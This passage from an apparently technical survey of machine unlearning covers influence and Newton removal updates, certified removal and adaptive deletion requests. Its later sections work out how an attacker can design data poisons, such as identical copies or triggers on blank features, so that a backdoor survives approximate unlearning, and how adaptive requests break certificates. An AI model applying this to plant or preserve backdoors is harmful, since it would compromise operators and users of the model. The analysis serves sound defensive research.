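where $s_j$ is the curvature that the data supply along the $j$-th of $d$ perpendicular directions, and $\lambda$ is the unscaled ridge penalty. Each term is less than one, so the average leverage stays below $d/n$, which is 21% for the cats and dogs and 1.3% for the film reviews. The influence update for a typical single review is therefore nearly the right length, while for a typical cat or dog it could be a fifth too short.

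Rubinstein and Hopkins tested this by fitting models to smaller and smaller random samples of the film reviews. The influence and rescaled estimates were both accurate when there were many more reviews than features. As the samples shrank, the influence estimates became much too small, while the rescaled estimates stayed close to the truth, though not perfectly in every sample.

Unlike a smaller sample, a stronger penalty reduces the error. Along a direction where the data supply a curvature of 10, the fraction in the sum is 91% if $\lambda=1$ but only 9% if $\lambda=100$. When most of the curvature comes from the penalty, removing data hardly changes the Hessian, so it matters little which Hessian the operator uses. On the dog and fish data, where features outnumber points, influence estimates were accurate only with a strong penalty. Few operators would choose such a penalty just to make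 removal easier, since it also shrinks the weights the model needs for prediction. Koh and colleagues chose their penalties by cross-validation, which picks the value that best predicts held-out data, and the chosen penalties were small compared with the largest curvature in the data.

### Proved rates for Gaussian features

For a long time, the proven bounds on the error were far larger than the errors measured in experiments. Koh and colleagues' bound on the Newton step's error is proportional to $1/(\sigma_{\min}+\lambda)^3$, where $\sigma_{\min}$ is the smallest curvature that the data supply in any direction. When there are more features than data points, $\sigma_{\min}$ is zero and this factor depends only on the penalty $\lambda$.

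Rubinstein and Hopkins (2026) estimated how large such bounds are for removing $k$ points from a logistic regression. If the penalty $\lambda$ is scaled by the number of points, the bounds are at least on the order of $k^2d/(n^2\lambda^3)$. A good choice of $\lambda$ is typically about $d/n$, which turns this into $k^2n/d^2$. With a million training points, 100 features and 10 removed points, the bound is about 10,000. The whole weight vector in their example has length about 1, so a bound this large is useless.

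The older proofs needed the loss to have some minimum curvature at all possible weights. In logistic regression, the data's curvature fades away as the weights grow, leaving only the penalty. Rubinstein and Hopkins need a minimum curvature only near the point where the Newton step lands. Their proof has two parts:

1. The gradient residual after the step is no larger than the change in the Hessian along the step, multiplied by the step itself.
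2. Around the landing point the loss curves upwards at no less than a known rate. The retrained model can therefore be no further away than the residual divided by this curvature, provided that this distance stays inside the region where the curvature bound holds.

The proofs assume independent standard normal features, no ridge penalty, and numbers of features and removed points that are both well below $\sqrt n$. For a random forget set, the Newton step is then about $\sqrt{kd}/n$ long. The Hessian changes by at most about $n$ per unit of distance, so the residual is about $n$ times the squared length of the step, or $kd/n$. Dividing by the curvature, which is also about $n$, gives an error of about $kd/n^2$. In the example with a million points, the step is about $3\times10^{-5}$ long, the residual is about 0.001 and the error is about $10^{-9}$.

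The table gives the rate for each update and its value at $n=1{,}000{,}000$, $d=100$ and $k=10$. The rates and values leave out constants and logarithmic factors, so only the orders of magnitude are meaningful.

| Distance | Random forget set | Worst-case forget set |
|---|---|---|
| Newton removal step to retrained model | $kd/n^2$, or $1.0\times10^{-9}$ | $(k^2+kd)/n^2$, or $1.1\times10^{-9}$ |
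| Influence update to Newton step | $(k^{3/2}d^{1/2}+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$, or $3.5\times10^{-9}$ | $(k^2+k^{1/2}d^{3/2})/n^2$, or $3.3\times10^{-9}$ |
| Rescaled influence to Newton step | at most $(kd+k^{3/2}d^{1/2})/n^2$, or $1.3\times10^{-9}$ | at most $(k^2+kd)/n^2$, or $1.1\times10^{-9}$ |
| Doubly rescaled influence to Newton step | at most $kd/n^2$, or $1.0\times10^{-9}$ | at most $(k^2+kd)/n^2$, or $1.1\times10^{-9}$ |

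The influence update appears to do slightly better in the worst case than on average, which is impossible. The missing constants account for this.

These distances are easier to interpret as shares of the change the operator wants to make. For random forget sets, dividing by the length of the Newton step gives a relative error of about $\sqrt{kd}/n$ for the Newton step, and a relative gap of about $(k+d)/n$ between the influence update and the Newton step. In the example these are 0.003% and 0.011%. The gap has two terms because the influence update leaves out both the average leverage of a single point, which is about $d/n$, and the share of the data being removed, which is $k/n$. One rescaling corrects for the leverage, and a second corrects for the removed share.

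The share $k/n$ matters more in large removals. Rubinstein and Hopkins conjecture that the rates for random forget sets also hold when $k$ and $d$ are sizeable fractions of $n$. If so, removing 10,000 of the million points would leave the influence update about 1% short, while the Newton step's error would be about 0.1%. Their experiments are consistent with this. On 65,536 simulated points with 512 features, and on the film reviews, the Newton step and the doubly rescaled update were much more accurate than the other two, especially when many points were removed at random. In the simulation $d$ was twice $\sqrt n$, outside the range the theorem covers.

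### The worst case among ordinary points

For the "worst-case" column, the theorem assumes that all $n$ points are drawn independently from the same distribution, and that the $k$ points removed are the ones whose removal gives the largest error. This would cover users who coordinate their deletion requests to do as much damage as possible, as long as their records were genuine, but not an attacker who plants data.

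A group of $k$ members who choose points whose gradients all point the same way gains little over a random group when $k$ is smaller than the number of features, $d$. Its total gradient grows in proportion to $k$, but a random group's total gradient is already about $\sqrt{kd}$, which is larger than $k$ when $k < d$.

Any group of $k$ points also has limited leverage. With Gaussian data, the curvature is about $n$ in every direction, and no $k$ points contribute more than about $k+d$ of it. In the example, any ten points have a combined leverage of at most about 0.01%, again ignoring constants and logarithms, whereas the 50-kilometre taxi trip had a leverage of 99.4% on its own. An attacker can plant points in directions where the other data contribute almost no curvature, such as the blank corner of an image, and the theorem's bounds do not apply there.

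### When there are as many features as points

*Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (Zou, Auddy and colleagues, 2025) studies models whose number of features, $d$, grows in proportion to the number of training points. It compares one Newton removal step with two, recomputing the gradient and Hessian after the first. In simulated logistic regressions with a ridge penalty, the distance to the retrained model shrank as $d^{-0.5}$ after one step and as $d^{-1.5}$ after two. At these rates, 100 times as many features and points would cut the error to a tenth after one step and a thousandth after two.

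These exponents are measured. When $k$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/3}$, the theorems bound the error by about $k^{3/2}/\sqrt n$ after one step and $k^3/n$ after two, up to logarithmic factors. The one-step bound matches the measured exponent, but the two-step bound is weaker than the measurement.

The one-step result also agrees with Rubinstein and Hopkins's conjecture. If $d$ is proportional to $n$, their rate of $kd/n^2$ becomes $k/n$. Zou and colleagues use features that are smaller by a factor of about $\sqrt n$, which makes the weights larger by the same factor and turns $k/n$ into $k/\sqrt n$. In the simulations, the one-step error grew in proportion to $k$.

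An error that shrinks this slowly is a problem for certified removal, which adds random noise to the updated weights to hide any remaining difference from the retrained model. The noise must be proportional to $r$, the largest error the update may have made. Zou and colleagues use a form of Laplace noise with a typical length of $dr/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means a stricter guarantee. With their features, this noise changes the model's score for a new input by about $\sqrt d\,r/\varepsilon$. After one step, $r$ is about $d^{-0.5}$, so the change is about $1/\varepsilon$ however much data there is. After two steps, $r$ is at most about $1/d$, so the change shrinks as the dataset grows. They concluded that one Newton step is not enough in this setting, even to remove a single point.

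*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (Pandey, Auddy and colleagues, 2025), a later paper with three of the same authors, reached a different conclusion from the same bound on the error. It used Gaussian noise, which has a typical length of only $\sqrt d\,r/\varepsilon$, so the change in the score is about $r/\varepsilon$, which shrinks even after one step. Its guarantee is also different, making it at least as hard to tell the unlearned model from the retrained one as to decide which of two bell curves, $\varepsilon$ standard deviations apart, produced a single number. The paper proves that one step is enough for this guarantee if $k$ grows more slowly than $n^{1/4}$, again ignoring logarithmic factors.

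Pandey and colleagues compared Laplace and Gaussian noise after one Newton step, in simulations with equal numbers of points and features, from 500 to 5,000. They measured the difference between the unlearned model's loss on new data and the retrained model's. With Laplace noise, this difference stayed roughly constant as the models grew, whether the forget set had one, five or ten points. With Gaussian noise, it fell roughly as $d^{-0.5}$. The number of steps an operator needs therefore depends on the noise and the guarantee as well as the accuracy of the update.

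Rubinstein and Hopkins point out that the constants in Zou and colleagues' analysis include a factor of about $1/\lambda^3$, so a weak penalty can require far more noise than the rates suggest. Both guarantees can also fail on datasets that the assumed distribution rarely produces, and a dataset with planted points may be one of them.

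## What does a certificate of removal guarantee?

Even an accurate removal step usually leaves a logistic model's weights slightly different from those of the retrained model. Certified removal adds random noise to training so that an observer cannot reliably distinguish this error from the noise. This probabilistic guarantee covers backdoors as well as privacy, but only under conditions that an attacker may be able to break.

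### Why a small distance is not enough

Guo and colleagues, who defined certified removal, give an example in which a tiny error in the weights reveals a deleted record. The example is a linear regression with a ridge penalty and as many features as training points. Each point has a one in its own feature and zeros elsewhere, and the labels are 1, 2, 3 and so on. The fifth weight is non-zero if the fifth point was in the training data and exactly zero if it was not.

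With a penalty of $\lambda=9$, not scaled by the number of points, the fifth weight is 0.5. The influence update lowers it to 0.05, while retraining gives 0. Anyone who sees 0.05 knows that the fifth point was in the training data, and anyone who also knows the penalty can work out that its label was 5. Any nonzero error, however small, would reveal just as much.

### The definition

Guo and colleagues therefore compare probabilities instead of distances, which requires some randomness in training. Removal is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every training set, every forget set and every set of models $T$,

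$$P(\text{unlearned model in }T)\le e^{\varepsilon}\,P(\text{retrained model in }T)+\delta ,$$

and the same holds with the two models swapped. If $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ are both zero, the two models have the same distribution. At $\varepsilon=1$, one probability can be up to 2.72 times the other. The parameter $\delta$ allows for rare exceptions.

Suppose an observer initially thinks a model is equally likely to have been produced by unlearning or by retraining. With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0$, inspecting the weights can make the observer at most 73% sure of either one.

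The inequality comes from differential privacy, which limits how much any single record can affect a trained model. A differentially private model needs no removal step because no record had much effect on it, but most such models are considerably less accurate. Certified removal is less demanding because a record may have a large effect as long as the operator can remove that effect later. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels an input by finding the most similar stored example, is not differentially private, but deleting a stored example removes its effect completely.

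### Hiding the error with noise

The operator draws a random vector $b$ before training. Each entry comes from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$, which here is a noise level and not the logistic function. The training loss becomes

$$L_b(w)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(w;x_i,y_i)+\frac{\lambda n}{2}\lVert w\rVert^2+b^\top w ,$$

with a penalty that grows with the number of points. The last term tilts the loss in a random direction and so moves its minimum.

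Now suppose the operator removes $m$ points and the update leaves a gradient residual $u$. At the updated weights $\tilde w$,

$$\sum_{i\notin F}\nabla\ell_i(\tilde w)+\lambda(n-m)\,\tilde w+b=u .$$

Moving $u$ to the left-hand side shows that the gradient would be zero if the noise had been $b-u$, so retraining with that noise would have produced exactly the updated weights. An observer who has the retained data can compute $b-u$ from the weights, but cannot separate $u$ from $b$. If $u$ is short compared with $\sigma$, $b-u$ is almost as likely a draw as $b$.

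For this noise, the guarantee requires a residual no longer than

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{c},\qquad c=\sqrt{2\log(1.5/\delta)} .$$

This limit is the removal budget. The full method has four steps:

1. Train with a random $b$ and set a running total $\beta$ to zero.
2. When a deletion request arrives, compute the Newton removal step from the current weights, using the Hessian of the retained data.
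3. Compute an upper bound on the residual that this step would add, and add the bound to $\beta$.
4. If $\beta$ is now above $\sigma\varepsilon/c$, retrain on the retained data with new noise and start a new total. Otherwise, apply the step.

Adding the lengths of the separate residuals is enough because each set of updated weights exactly minimises a loss with slightly different noise. The analysis of the next removal can start from that minimum, and the combined residual is never longer than this sum.

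In linear regression, the Newton removal step leaves no residual, so the operator needs no noise and gets the guarantee with $\varepsilon=0$.

### Bounding the residual

In logistic regression, a residual appears because the curvature changes as the weights move. For a single removal, Guo and colleagues prove that the residual is no longer than

$$\frac{4\gamma C^2}{\lambda^2(n-1)} .$$

- $\gamma$ limits how fast one point's curvature can change as its score changes.
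- $C$ is the greatest possible length of the gradient of one point's loss.
- $\lambda$ is the ridge penalty, scaled by the number of points.
- $n$ is the number of training points before the removal.

The bound follows from the length of the Newton removal step. The gradient to be corrected is at most $2C$ long, with up to $C$ from the point itself and up to $C$ from its share of the penalty. The penalty gives the retained loss a curvature of at least $\lambda(n-1)$ in every direction, so the step is at most $2C/(\lambda(n-1))$ long. Along the step, the Hessian changes by at most $\gamma(n-1)$ times the step's length. Multiplying this change by the step's length gives the bound.

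For logistic regression with feature vectors no longer than 1, Guo and colleagues use $C=1$ and $\gamma=1/4$. With 10,001 points and $\lambda=0.001$, the bound for one removal is 100. This is hundreds of times a typical budget, as the worked budget below shows.

They therefore derive a second bound from the step $\Delta$ that the operator has actually computed:

$$\gamma\,\lVert X\rVert\,\lVert\Delta\rVert\,\lVert X\Delta\rVert .$$

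The rows of $X$ are the retained points, and $\lVert X\rVert$ is the largest factor by which $X$ can stretch a vector. The vector $X\Delta$ lists how much the step changes each retained point's score. A removal that hardly changes these scores therefore adds little to the error bound.

On handwritten digits, this data-dependent bound was several orders of magnitude below the worst-case bound, but still far above the true residual. It is loose partly because it uses $\gamma = 1/4$, while the curvature $p(1-p)$ never changes faster than about 0.096 per unit of score. Replacing 1/4 with 0.096 would cut every bound by more than half.

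For a batch of $m$ points, the worst-case bound becomes $4\gamma m^2C^2/(\lambda^2(n-m))$. The error can grow with the square of the batch size because the step can be $m$ times longer and the curvature can change $m$ times as much along it. If the operator removes the points one at a time and recomputes the Hessian after each, the errors add up, so the total grows roughly in proportion to $m$.

### A worked budget

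With $\sigma=1$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, $c$ is 4.39 and the budget is about 0.23. Doubling either $\sigma$ or $\varepsilon$ doubles the budget. The choice of $\delta$ matters much less, as making it 10,000 times smaller only reduces the budget to 0.16.

The earlier survey example shows how quickly removals can use this up. The model is fitted to ten "yes" and ten "no" answers, with a fixed penalty of 1. For simplicity, suppose the random noise happened to be zero. The operator removes five "no" answers one at a time, using $\gamma=1/4$.

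| "No" answers removed | Bound for this removal | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.036 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.041 | 0.077 |
| 3 | 0.046 | 0.123 |
| 4 | 0.054 | 0.177 |
| 5 | 0.064 | 0.241 |

The fifth request takes the total over the budget, so the operator retrains. Removing all five answers in one batch would also trigger retraining, because the bound would be 1.04, more than four times the budget. The true residual after the batch step is only 0.044, so the cause of that retraining would be a loose bound rather than a poor update.

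### Accuracy and speed in practice

More noise or a stronger penalty allows more removals before retraining but makes the model less accurate. Guo and colleagues measured this trade-off with $\delta=0.0001$. In their simplest test, which used the digit classifier mentioned earlier, removal was about 390 times faster than training.

They also trained classifiers on features from large neural networks that had learned from public data, so that only the final logistic regressions needed a certificate. One task was sorting a million photographs from the LSUN dataset into ten kinds of scene. A model without noise was 88.6% accurate. At $\varepsilon=1$, a model that could handle over 10,000 removals before retraining was 83.3% accurate. The error rate therefore rose by nearly half, from 11.4% to 16.7%, though Guo and colleagues call the drop in accuracy small. Each removal took 0.48 seconds, compared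 with 124 seconds for training. On film reviews, a removal took 0.07 seconds and training took 61.5 seconds.

When there is no public data for learning the features, the operator can train the feature network with differential privacy and use certified removal only for the last layer. The $\varepsilon$ values of the two parts add up, as do their $\delta$ values. On photographs of house numbers, with $\varepsilon$ at about 0.1 and support for ten removals, this combination was 71.2% accurate, compared with 22.7% for a network trained entirely with differential privacy.

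Removing some points requires a much larger change to the model than removing others. When Guo and colleagues sorted the digits by the length of their removal steps, the longest steps belonged to oddly shaped threes and eights, and the shortest to typical ones. Unusual points therefore use up the budget fastest, which an attacker could exploit to force retraining.

### What the certificate means for a backdoor

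The set $T$ in the definition can be any set of models, including all those with a particular backdoor. Suppose a model counts as backdoored if its attack success rate is above 50%, and a retrained model would be backdoored with probability 1%. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the probability that the unlearned model is backdoored is at most

$$2.718\times0.01+0.0001\approx2.7\% .$$

The limit rises steeply with $\varepsilon$. It would be 1.1% at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and 20% at $\varepsilon=3$. Above about $\varepsilon=4.6$, it passes 100% and no longer limits anything.

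These probabilities refer to the random noise in training, so the 2.7% is the chance of ending up with a backdoored model, not the share of triggered inputs that the model gets wrong. The same inequality also limits the average of that share. If retrained models average a 1% attack success rate, unlearned models average at most about 2.7%.

The operator does not need to know the trigger, or even that there is one, because the inequality holds for every set of models. This guarantee is much stronger than one based on testing the unlearned model on a few suspected triggers. But the certificate only compares the unlearned model with a retrained one, so it does not help when the retrained model would have the backdoor too.

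### When the guarantee applies

The forget set must contain all the poisons. Any that the operator misses count as retained data, so the retrained model learns from them. If the operator removes 90 of 100 poisons, the certificate guarantees only that the result resembles a model trained on the retained data, including the other ten poisons.

Feature vectors must also have limited length. Both bounds assume a maximum length of 1, but if white pixels have the value 1, a white patch of three by three pixels has length 3. With a maximum length of $R$, the data-dependent bound must be $R$ times larger. The operator therefore has to rescale every point, including any planted ones, before training. Zou and colleagues point out that the worst-case quantities behind such guarantees can be unbounded when there are about as many features as points. Guo and colleagues' definition is better suited to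 removing poisons because, unlike Zou and colleagues' guarantee, it makes no exception for unusual datasets.

Training must reach the exact minimum. If the optimiser stops while the gradient still has length 0.05, that remaining gradient uses more than a fifth of a 0.23 budget before the first removal. The bounds also hold only if the Hessian is computed on the retained data.

The noise has to stay secret, because an observer who knows $b$ can subtract it and recover the residual. Secrecy is hard to maintain against a white-box attacker. At the trained weights the gradient is zero, so

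$$b=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\nabla\ell_i(w^*)-\lambda n\,w^* ,$$

and anyone with the full training data and the published weights can compute it.

The proof also has a gap here, because it treats the residual and the noise as independent. The noise affects the weights from which the removal step starts, and so affects the residual. Guo and colleagues assume that their limit on the residual does not depend on the noise, but the data-dependent bound is calculated from those same weights. The effect is probably small if the residual varies little with the noise, but the proof does not account for it.

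Finally, the certificate applies to one published model at a time. Neel, Roth and Sharifi-Malvajerdi (2020) note in *Descent-to-Delete* that Guo and colleagues' removal step is deterministic, so it does not protect a deleted record from someone who sees the model before and after the deletion. The difference between the two models is the removal step, which depends directly on the record. This is a problem for privacy but not for backdoor removal, where only the final model's behaviour matters.

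### Deletion requests that depend on the model

People may ask for deletion because of what a published model reveals about them. Such requests are adaptive, meaning they depend on earlier models. Cianfarani and Cohen (2026), in *Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning*, give the example of a woman who at first sees no reason to delete her data. Several updates later, the model starts repeating her personal information, and she asks to have it removed. They report that definitions of unlearning that ignore this dependence remain popular.

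Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*, showed that adaptive deletion requests can break even a method that is exact for requests fixed in advance. The method, SISA, randomly splits the training data into shards and trains a separate model on each. The models vote on predictions. To delete a point, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contained it.

In their example, every training point appears twice, and each of three models memorises its own shard. The models' vote is right only when the two copies are in different shards, which happens for about two thirds of the points. An attacker asks to delete exactly those points. The vote is then wrong on every remaining point, whereas retraining with a new random split would get about two thirds of them right.

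Gupta and colleagues also attacked SISA with neural networks on three image datasets. They guessed each image's shard by finding the model most confident in the image's correct label, then deleted the images that seemed to belong to half of the shards. Models from those shards then tended to be less accurate than the others, a pattern that retraining would not produce. Adding modest noise during training stopped the attack. They proved that a method's guarantee for fixed requests extends to adaptive ones if the published outputs are differentially private with respect to the random choices made in training. The constants in this theorem are too large to be useful in most realistic settings.

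Guo and colleagues' method draws its noise before training and keeps it through later removals. Gupta and colleagues nevertheless list it among the methods already safe against adaptive requests, because they say its noise is added after the optimisation. By their own reasoning, methods that depend on randomness from training are generally not safe against such requests.

The guarantee can fail in a simple case. Let $\sigma=1$, and suppose a white-box requester computes $b$ and asks for a deletion only if its first entry is above 2. With a budget of 0.23, the unlearned weights then always correspond to noise with a first entry above 1.77. Retraining draws fresh noise, whose first entry is that large only about 4% of the time. At $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.0001$, the certificate would limit this probability to about 10% for the unlearned model, but it is actually 100%. The requester only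 needs to see the first published model. If the whole list of requests was fixed right after that, the requester would still count as non-adaptive under Cianfarani and Cohen's definition, but not under Gupta and colleagues' definition.

Adaptive requests can also reveal deleted data when removal is perfect. In *Forget Unlearning* (2022), Chourasia and Shah consider a "model" that is the sum of three records: −2, 2 and a private value that is either −1 or 1. If the sum is negative, people delete all the negative records. Otherwise, they delete all the positive ones. The new sum is 2 if the private value was −1, and −2 if it was 1. An observer who knows this rule can therefore identify the deleted value from the new sum alone, even though the new model is identical to a retrained one. Chourasia and Shah conclude that privacy under adaptive requests also requires protecting the records that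 remain. An operator removing poisons has less reason to worry about this example, because that operator wants a retrained model.

### Fresh noise for each release

Drawing new noise each time a model is published avoids several of these problems and limits what an observer can learn by comparing the models before and after a deletion. Neel and colleagues take a few gradient steps on the updated data after each request, then add Gaussian noise to the published weights. For strongly convex, smooth losses, their method can handle an endless series of requests without its error growing, whereas Guo and colleagues' error bound grows with every removal until the operator has to retrain.

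Neel and colleagues also distinguish operators who may keep a secret, noise-free copy of the weights from those who may keep only what they publish. They call the second case perfect unlearning, because nothing the operator keeps reveals the deleted record.

Sekhari and colleagues (2021) define a related guarantee, which Chourasia and Shah restate alongside Guo and colleagues' version. It runs the unlearning algorithm on both the original model and one retrained without the deleted data, giving the retrained model an empty deletion request. Both outputs then include the noise added during unlearning, so training need not be random. *Less Noise, Same Certificate* (2026) uses this setup to reduce the noise. Unlearning and retraining end with the same retained data, so both can base their noise level on those data instead of using one large enough for any possible dataset.

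Shang, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Error Accumulation in Second-Order Sequential Machine Unlearning*, studied how many Newton steps each deletion needs when an operator removes a fixed fraction of the data one point at a time. The number depends on what the operator may keep and on whether the guarantee covers each published model separately or the whole sequence together. Their method measures the gradient residual after each step and stops when the residual is small enough.

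| What the operator may keep | Each model separately | Whole sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Secret noise-free weights | 1 step | 2 steps |
| Published weights only | 2 steps | 3 steps |

Protecting the whole sequence of $T$ deletions at the same accuracy takes $\sqrt{T}$ times as much noise. An operator who keeps only the published weights must also start each deletion from a noisy model. In a simulated logistic regression with 1,200 points and 300 features, the last of 300 deletions started about 3,300 times further from the retrained model than the method allows. One step reduced the distance to 139 times the limit, and the final weights were well within the limit.

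These step counts hold with high probability when the features are normally distributed and there are fewer features than data points. Shang and colleagues also assume that the order of deletions does not depend on the data, and they leave adaptive requests to future work.

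## How can a backdoor survive when every poison is removed?

Retraining a linear or logistic model without the poisons removes everything the model learned from them. If the operator uses a one-step update instead, a backdoor can survive only in the difference between the updated weights $\hat w$ and the retrained weights $w_R$. For a trigger $v$,

$$v^\top\hat w=v^\top w_R+v^\top(\hat w-w_R).$$

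The first term is the retrained model's response to the trigger. It is zero if the trigger sits on features that are blank in all the clean data. The attacker has to make the second term large.

This argument applies only to the weights that retraining refits. If a neural network that supplies the features was also trained on the poisons, refitting the last layer does not undo their effect on that network.

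### The attacker's optimisation problem

An ordinary backdoor attacker chooses poisons so that the trained model obeys the trigger. An attacker who expects a removal, and knows the formula, can aim at the updated model instead. Let $D$ be the clean training data, $P$ the poisons, $y_t$ the target label and $U$ the operator's update. With $N$ sample inputs $x_i$, the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{P}\ \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell\bigl(\hat w(P);\,x_i+v,\,y_t\bigr),\qquad \hat w(P)=U\bigl(w^*(P),P\bigr),$$

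$$w^*(P)=\arg\min_w L(w;D\cup P).$$

The problem has two levels because the attacker must work out what model each candidate set of poisons would produce. The attacker can add at most $m$ poisons, and each may have to stay within a distance $r$ of a genuine example so that it looks normal. If $U$ is retraining, $\hat w(P)$ is the same for every $P$, so there is nothing to optimise.

Marchant and colleagues solved a problem of this form for a different purpose, to make removal slow. Their attacker changes the poisons' features but not their labels, follows the gradient of the objective, and moves any poison that exceeds the limit back within it. The objective's gradient must include the poisons' effect on the trained weights. The training gradient is zero at those weights, and differentiating this condition gives the effect as $-H^{-1}$ times the change in the training gradient. The attacker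 therefore needs the same inverse Hessian as the operator.

Marchant and colleagues found that their attacker could save time by treating the trained model as if the poisons had not affected it. A backdoor attacker cannot use this shortcut, because a model unaffected by the poisons has no backdoor to preserve.

### A ridge regression example

In the simplest cases, the attacker does not need a computer search. The figures below are illustrations calculated from the update formulas, not measurements on real data.

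Suppose a ridge regression has a weight $w$ on a trigger feature that is zero in all the clean data. The loss is $\tfrac12(wx-y)^2$ per point and the unscaled penalty is $\tfrac12\lambda w^2$. The attacker plants $k$ identical poisons, each with a trigger of size $a$, a label of 1 and nothing else. Setting the gradient to zero gives

$$w^*=\frac{ka}{ka^2+\lambda}.$$

With $k=9$, $a=1$ and $\lambda=1$, the trained weight is 0.90. Each poison has an error of 0.1, so their gradients sum to $-0.9$. The Hessian is 10, with 9 from the poisons and 1 from the penalty. The operator now removes all nine poisons.

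| Method | Reduction in the trigger weight | Weight afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Influence update | $0.9/10=0.09$ | 0.81 |
| Rescaled influence | $0.09/0.9=0.10$ | 0.80 |
| Newton removal step | $0.9/1=0.90$ | 0 |
| Retraining | 0.90 | 0 |

The influence update leaves 90% of the backdoor in place. The model fits the poisons well, so their gradient is small, and the update divides it by a Hessian that consists mostly of the poisons' own curvature. Once the poisons are gone, only the penalty acts on the backdoor's weight. The penalty's curvature is 1, so dividing the same gradient by it gives a step ten times as long.

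The general rule follows from the balance at the end of training. Only the poisons and the penalty act on the trigger weight, so the poisons' total gradient must be $-\lambda w^*$. The influence update therefore gives

$$w_{\text{inf}}=w^*-\frac{\lambda w^*}{ka^2+\lambda}=\frac{ka^2}{ka^2+\lambda}\,w^*.$$

The same fraction determines how much of the gap to the target label the trigger closes during training. If the trigger closes 90% of the gap before removal, it closes 81% afterwards, and if it closes 10%, it closes 1% afterwards. The influence update therefore works well only against weak backdoors.

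The next table applies this rule to white patches. It uses penalties and poison counts from the earlier discussion of what decides whether a model learns a backdoor. A three-by-three patch has $a^2=9$ and a six-by-six patch has $a^2=36$.

| Patch | $\lambda$ | Poisons | Gap closed before removal | After the influence update | After rescaled influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 1,000 | 15 | 11.9% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
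| 3 × 3 | 1,000 | 150 | 57.4% | 33.0% | 32.9% |
| 6 × 6 | 1,000 | 15 | 35.1% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| 3 × 3 | 1 | 15 | 99.3% | 98.5% | 98.5% |

These percentages are exact for poisons that contain only the trigger. They are approximately right for poisoned photographs or digits if there are enough clean images to keep the other weights nearly constant.

For linear regression with any number of features, the error that remains after the influence update is

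$$w_{\text{inf}}-w_R=H^{-1}C_F\,(w^*-w_R),$$

where $C_F$ is the poisons' total curvature. The matrix $H^{-1}C_F$ measures the share of all curvature that the poisons supply, which an attacker can bring close to one by choosing a direction that the clean data do not use.

Izzo and colleagues designed the feature injection test to check for this kind of failure. They add a feature that is non-zero only in the forget set and perfectly predicts its label, then measure how much of the feature's weight remains after removal. Retraining without the forget set gives this feature zero weight for any positive penalty. In the example above, the influence update would score 0.9, where 0 is perfect and 1 means nothing changed. When they ran the test on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, the influence update came closer to the retrained weights overall than the projective residual update did,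 but it failed to remove the injected feature. An operator who checks only the overall distance from the retrained weights can therefore miss a surviving backdoor.

### Copies defeat the rescaled update

The leverage correction makes rescaled influence functions exact for removing a single point in linear regression, so they would completely remove the effect of a lone poison. In a related test with a logistic model, Rubinstein and Hopkins added one mislabelled test image to a training set of trucks and cars, then estimated how removing it would change the model's prediction for that image. The influence estimates were typically too small, while the rescaled ones were much closer to the true change.

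The attacker can get around this correction by planting copies. In the nine-poison example, each poison has a leverage of only 0.1, because the other eight supply most of the curvature in the same direction. Adding up nine separate corrections never accounts for all nine leaving together. The share of the trigger weight that remains is

$$\frac{(k-1)a^2}{(k-1)a^2+\lambda},$$

which is zero for one poison, one half for two and 89% for nine, with $a=\lambda=1$.

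This is consistent with Rubinstein and Hopkins's theorem, which bounds the difference between the rescaled update and the Newton removal step. The theorem holds only up to a certain number of removals, which depends on how much any two points overlap. For the nine copies, the overlap is 0.1, so the theorem covers removing at most four. For identical poisons on a blank feature, it covers removing all $k$ only if $(k+1)a^2\le\lambda$, so the penalty must supply more curvature than the poisons do. A backdoor that weak closes less than half the gap to its target even before removal. Rubinstein and Hopkins do not expect their method to be a secure general defence against poisoning.

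### The projective and first-order updates

The projective residual update can change the weights only in directions that the deleted points span, so its success against a backdoor depends on what the poisoned images contain besides the trigger. If they contain only the trigger, the update removes the backdoor completely. But suppose every poison is a copy of one image, with squared length $a^2$ in the trigger patch and $b^2$ elsewhere. If the clean data keep the other weights nearly unchanged when the model is retrained, the update removes only a fraction $a^2/(a^2+b^2)$ of the trigger weight. With $a^2=9$ and $b^2=91$, 91% of the trigger weight remains.

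The updated model still gives the right answer on the poisons because the update offsets the remaining trigger weight by lowering the weights on the rest of that image. An operator who tests the model only on the deleted points would therefore miss that the trigger still works on images that look different. A more varied set of poisons lets the update change the weights in more directions. If 90 poisons have the same patch but do not overlap elsewhere, the update leaves only about 10% of the trigger weight.

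With an unlearning rate of $\tau$, the first-order update leaves a fraction $1-\tau\lambda$ of the weight on a trigger feature that is blank in the clean data. With $\lambda=1$ and $\tau=0.001$, for example, 99.9% of that weight would remain. Only $\tau=1/\lambda$ removes the backdoor exactly, but a rate that large would usually overshoot on features that the clean data do use, where the curvature is much higher than $\lambda$.

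### A logistic regression example

In logistic regression, the Newton removal step is no longer exact, which gives the attacker another source of error to exploit. For example, a model has one trigger weight $w$ and an unscaled penalty of $\tfrac12w^2$. The trigger feature equals 1 in ten clean points labeled $-1$. The attacker adds 90 poisons labeled $+1$, in which the trigger feature also equals 1.

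Training solves $100\,\sigma(w)+w=90$, which gives a weight of 1.99 and a probability of 0.88 for the attacker's label. The poisons' gradients add up to $-10.79$. The Hessian is 11.55 for all the data and 2.06 for the retained data.

| Method | Trigger weight | Probability of the attacker's label |
|---|---|---|
| Before removal | 1.99 | 0.88 |
| Influence update | 1.06 | 0.74 |
| Rescaled influence | 1.05 | 0.74 |
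| Newton removal step | −3.26 | 0.04 |
| Retraining | −1.63 | 0.16 |

After the influence update, the model still gives the attacker's answer. The Newton removal step overshoots, making the model more certain of the clean label than the ten clean points justify. At the starting weight, the model confidently misclassifies those ten points, so they contribute little curvature. Their curvature rises as the weight falls, which should shorten the step, but a one-step formula uses only the curvature at the starting weight.

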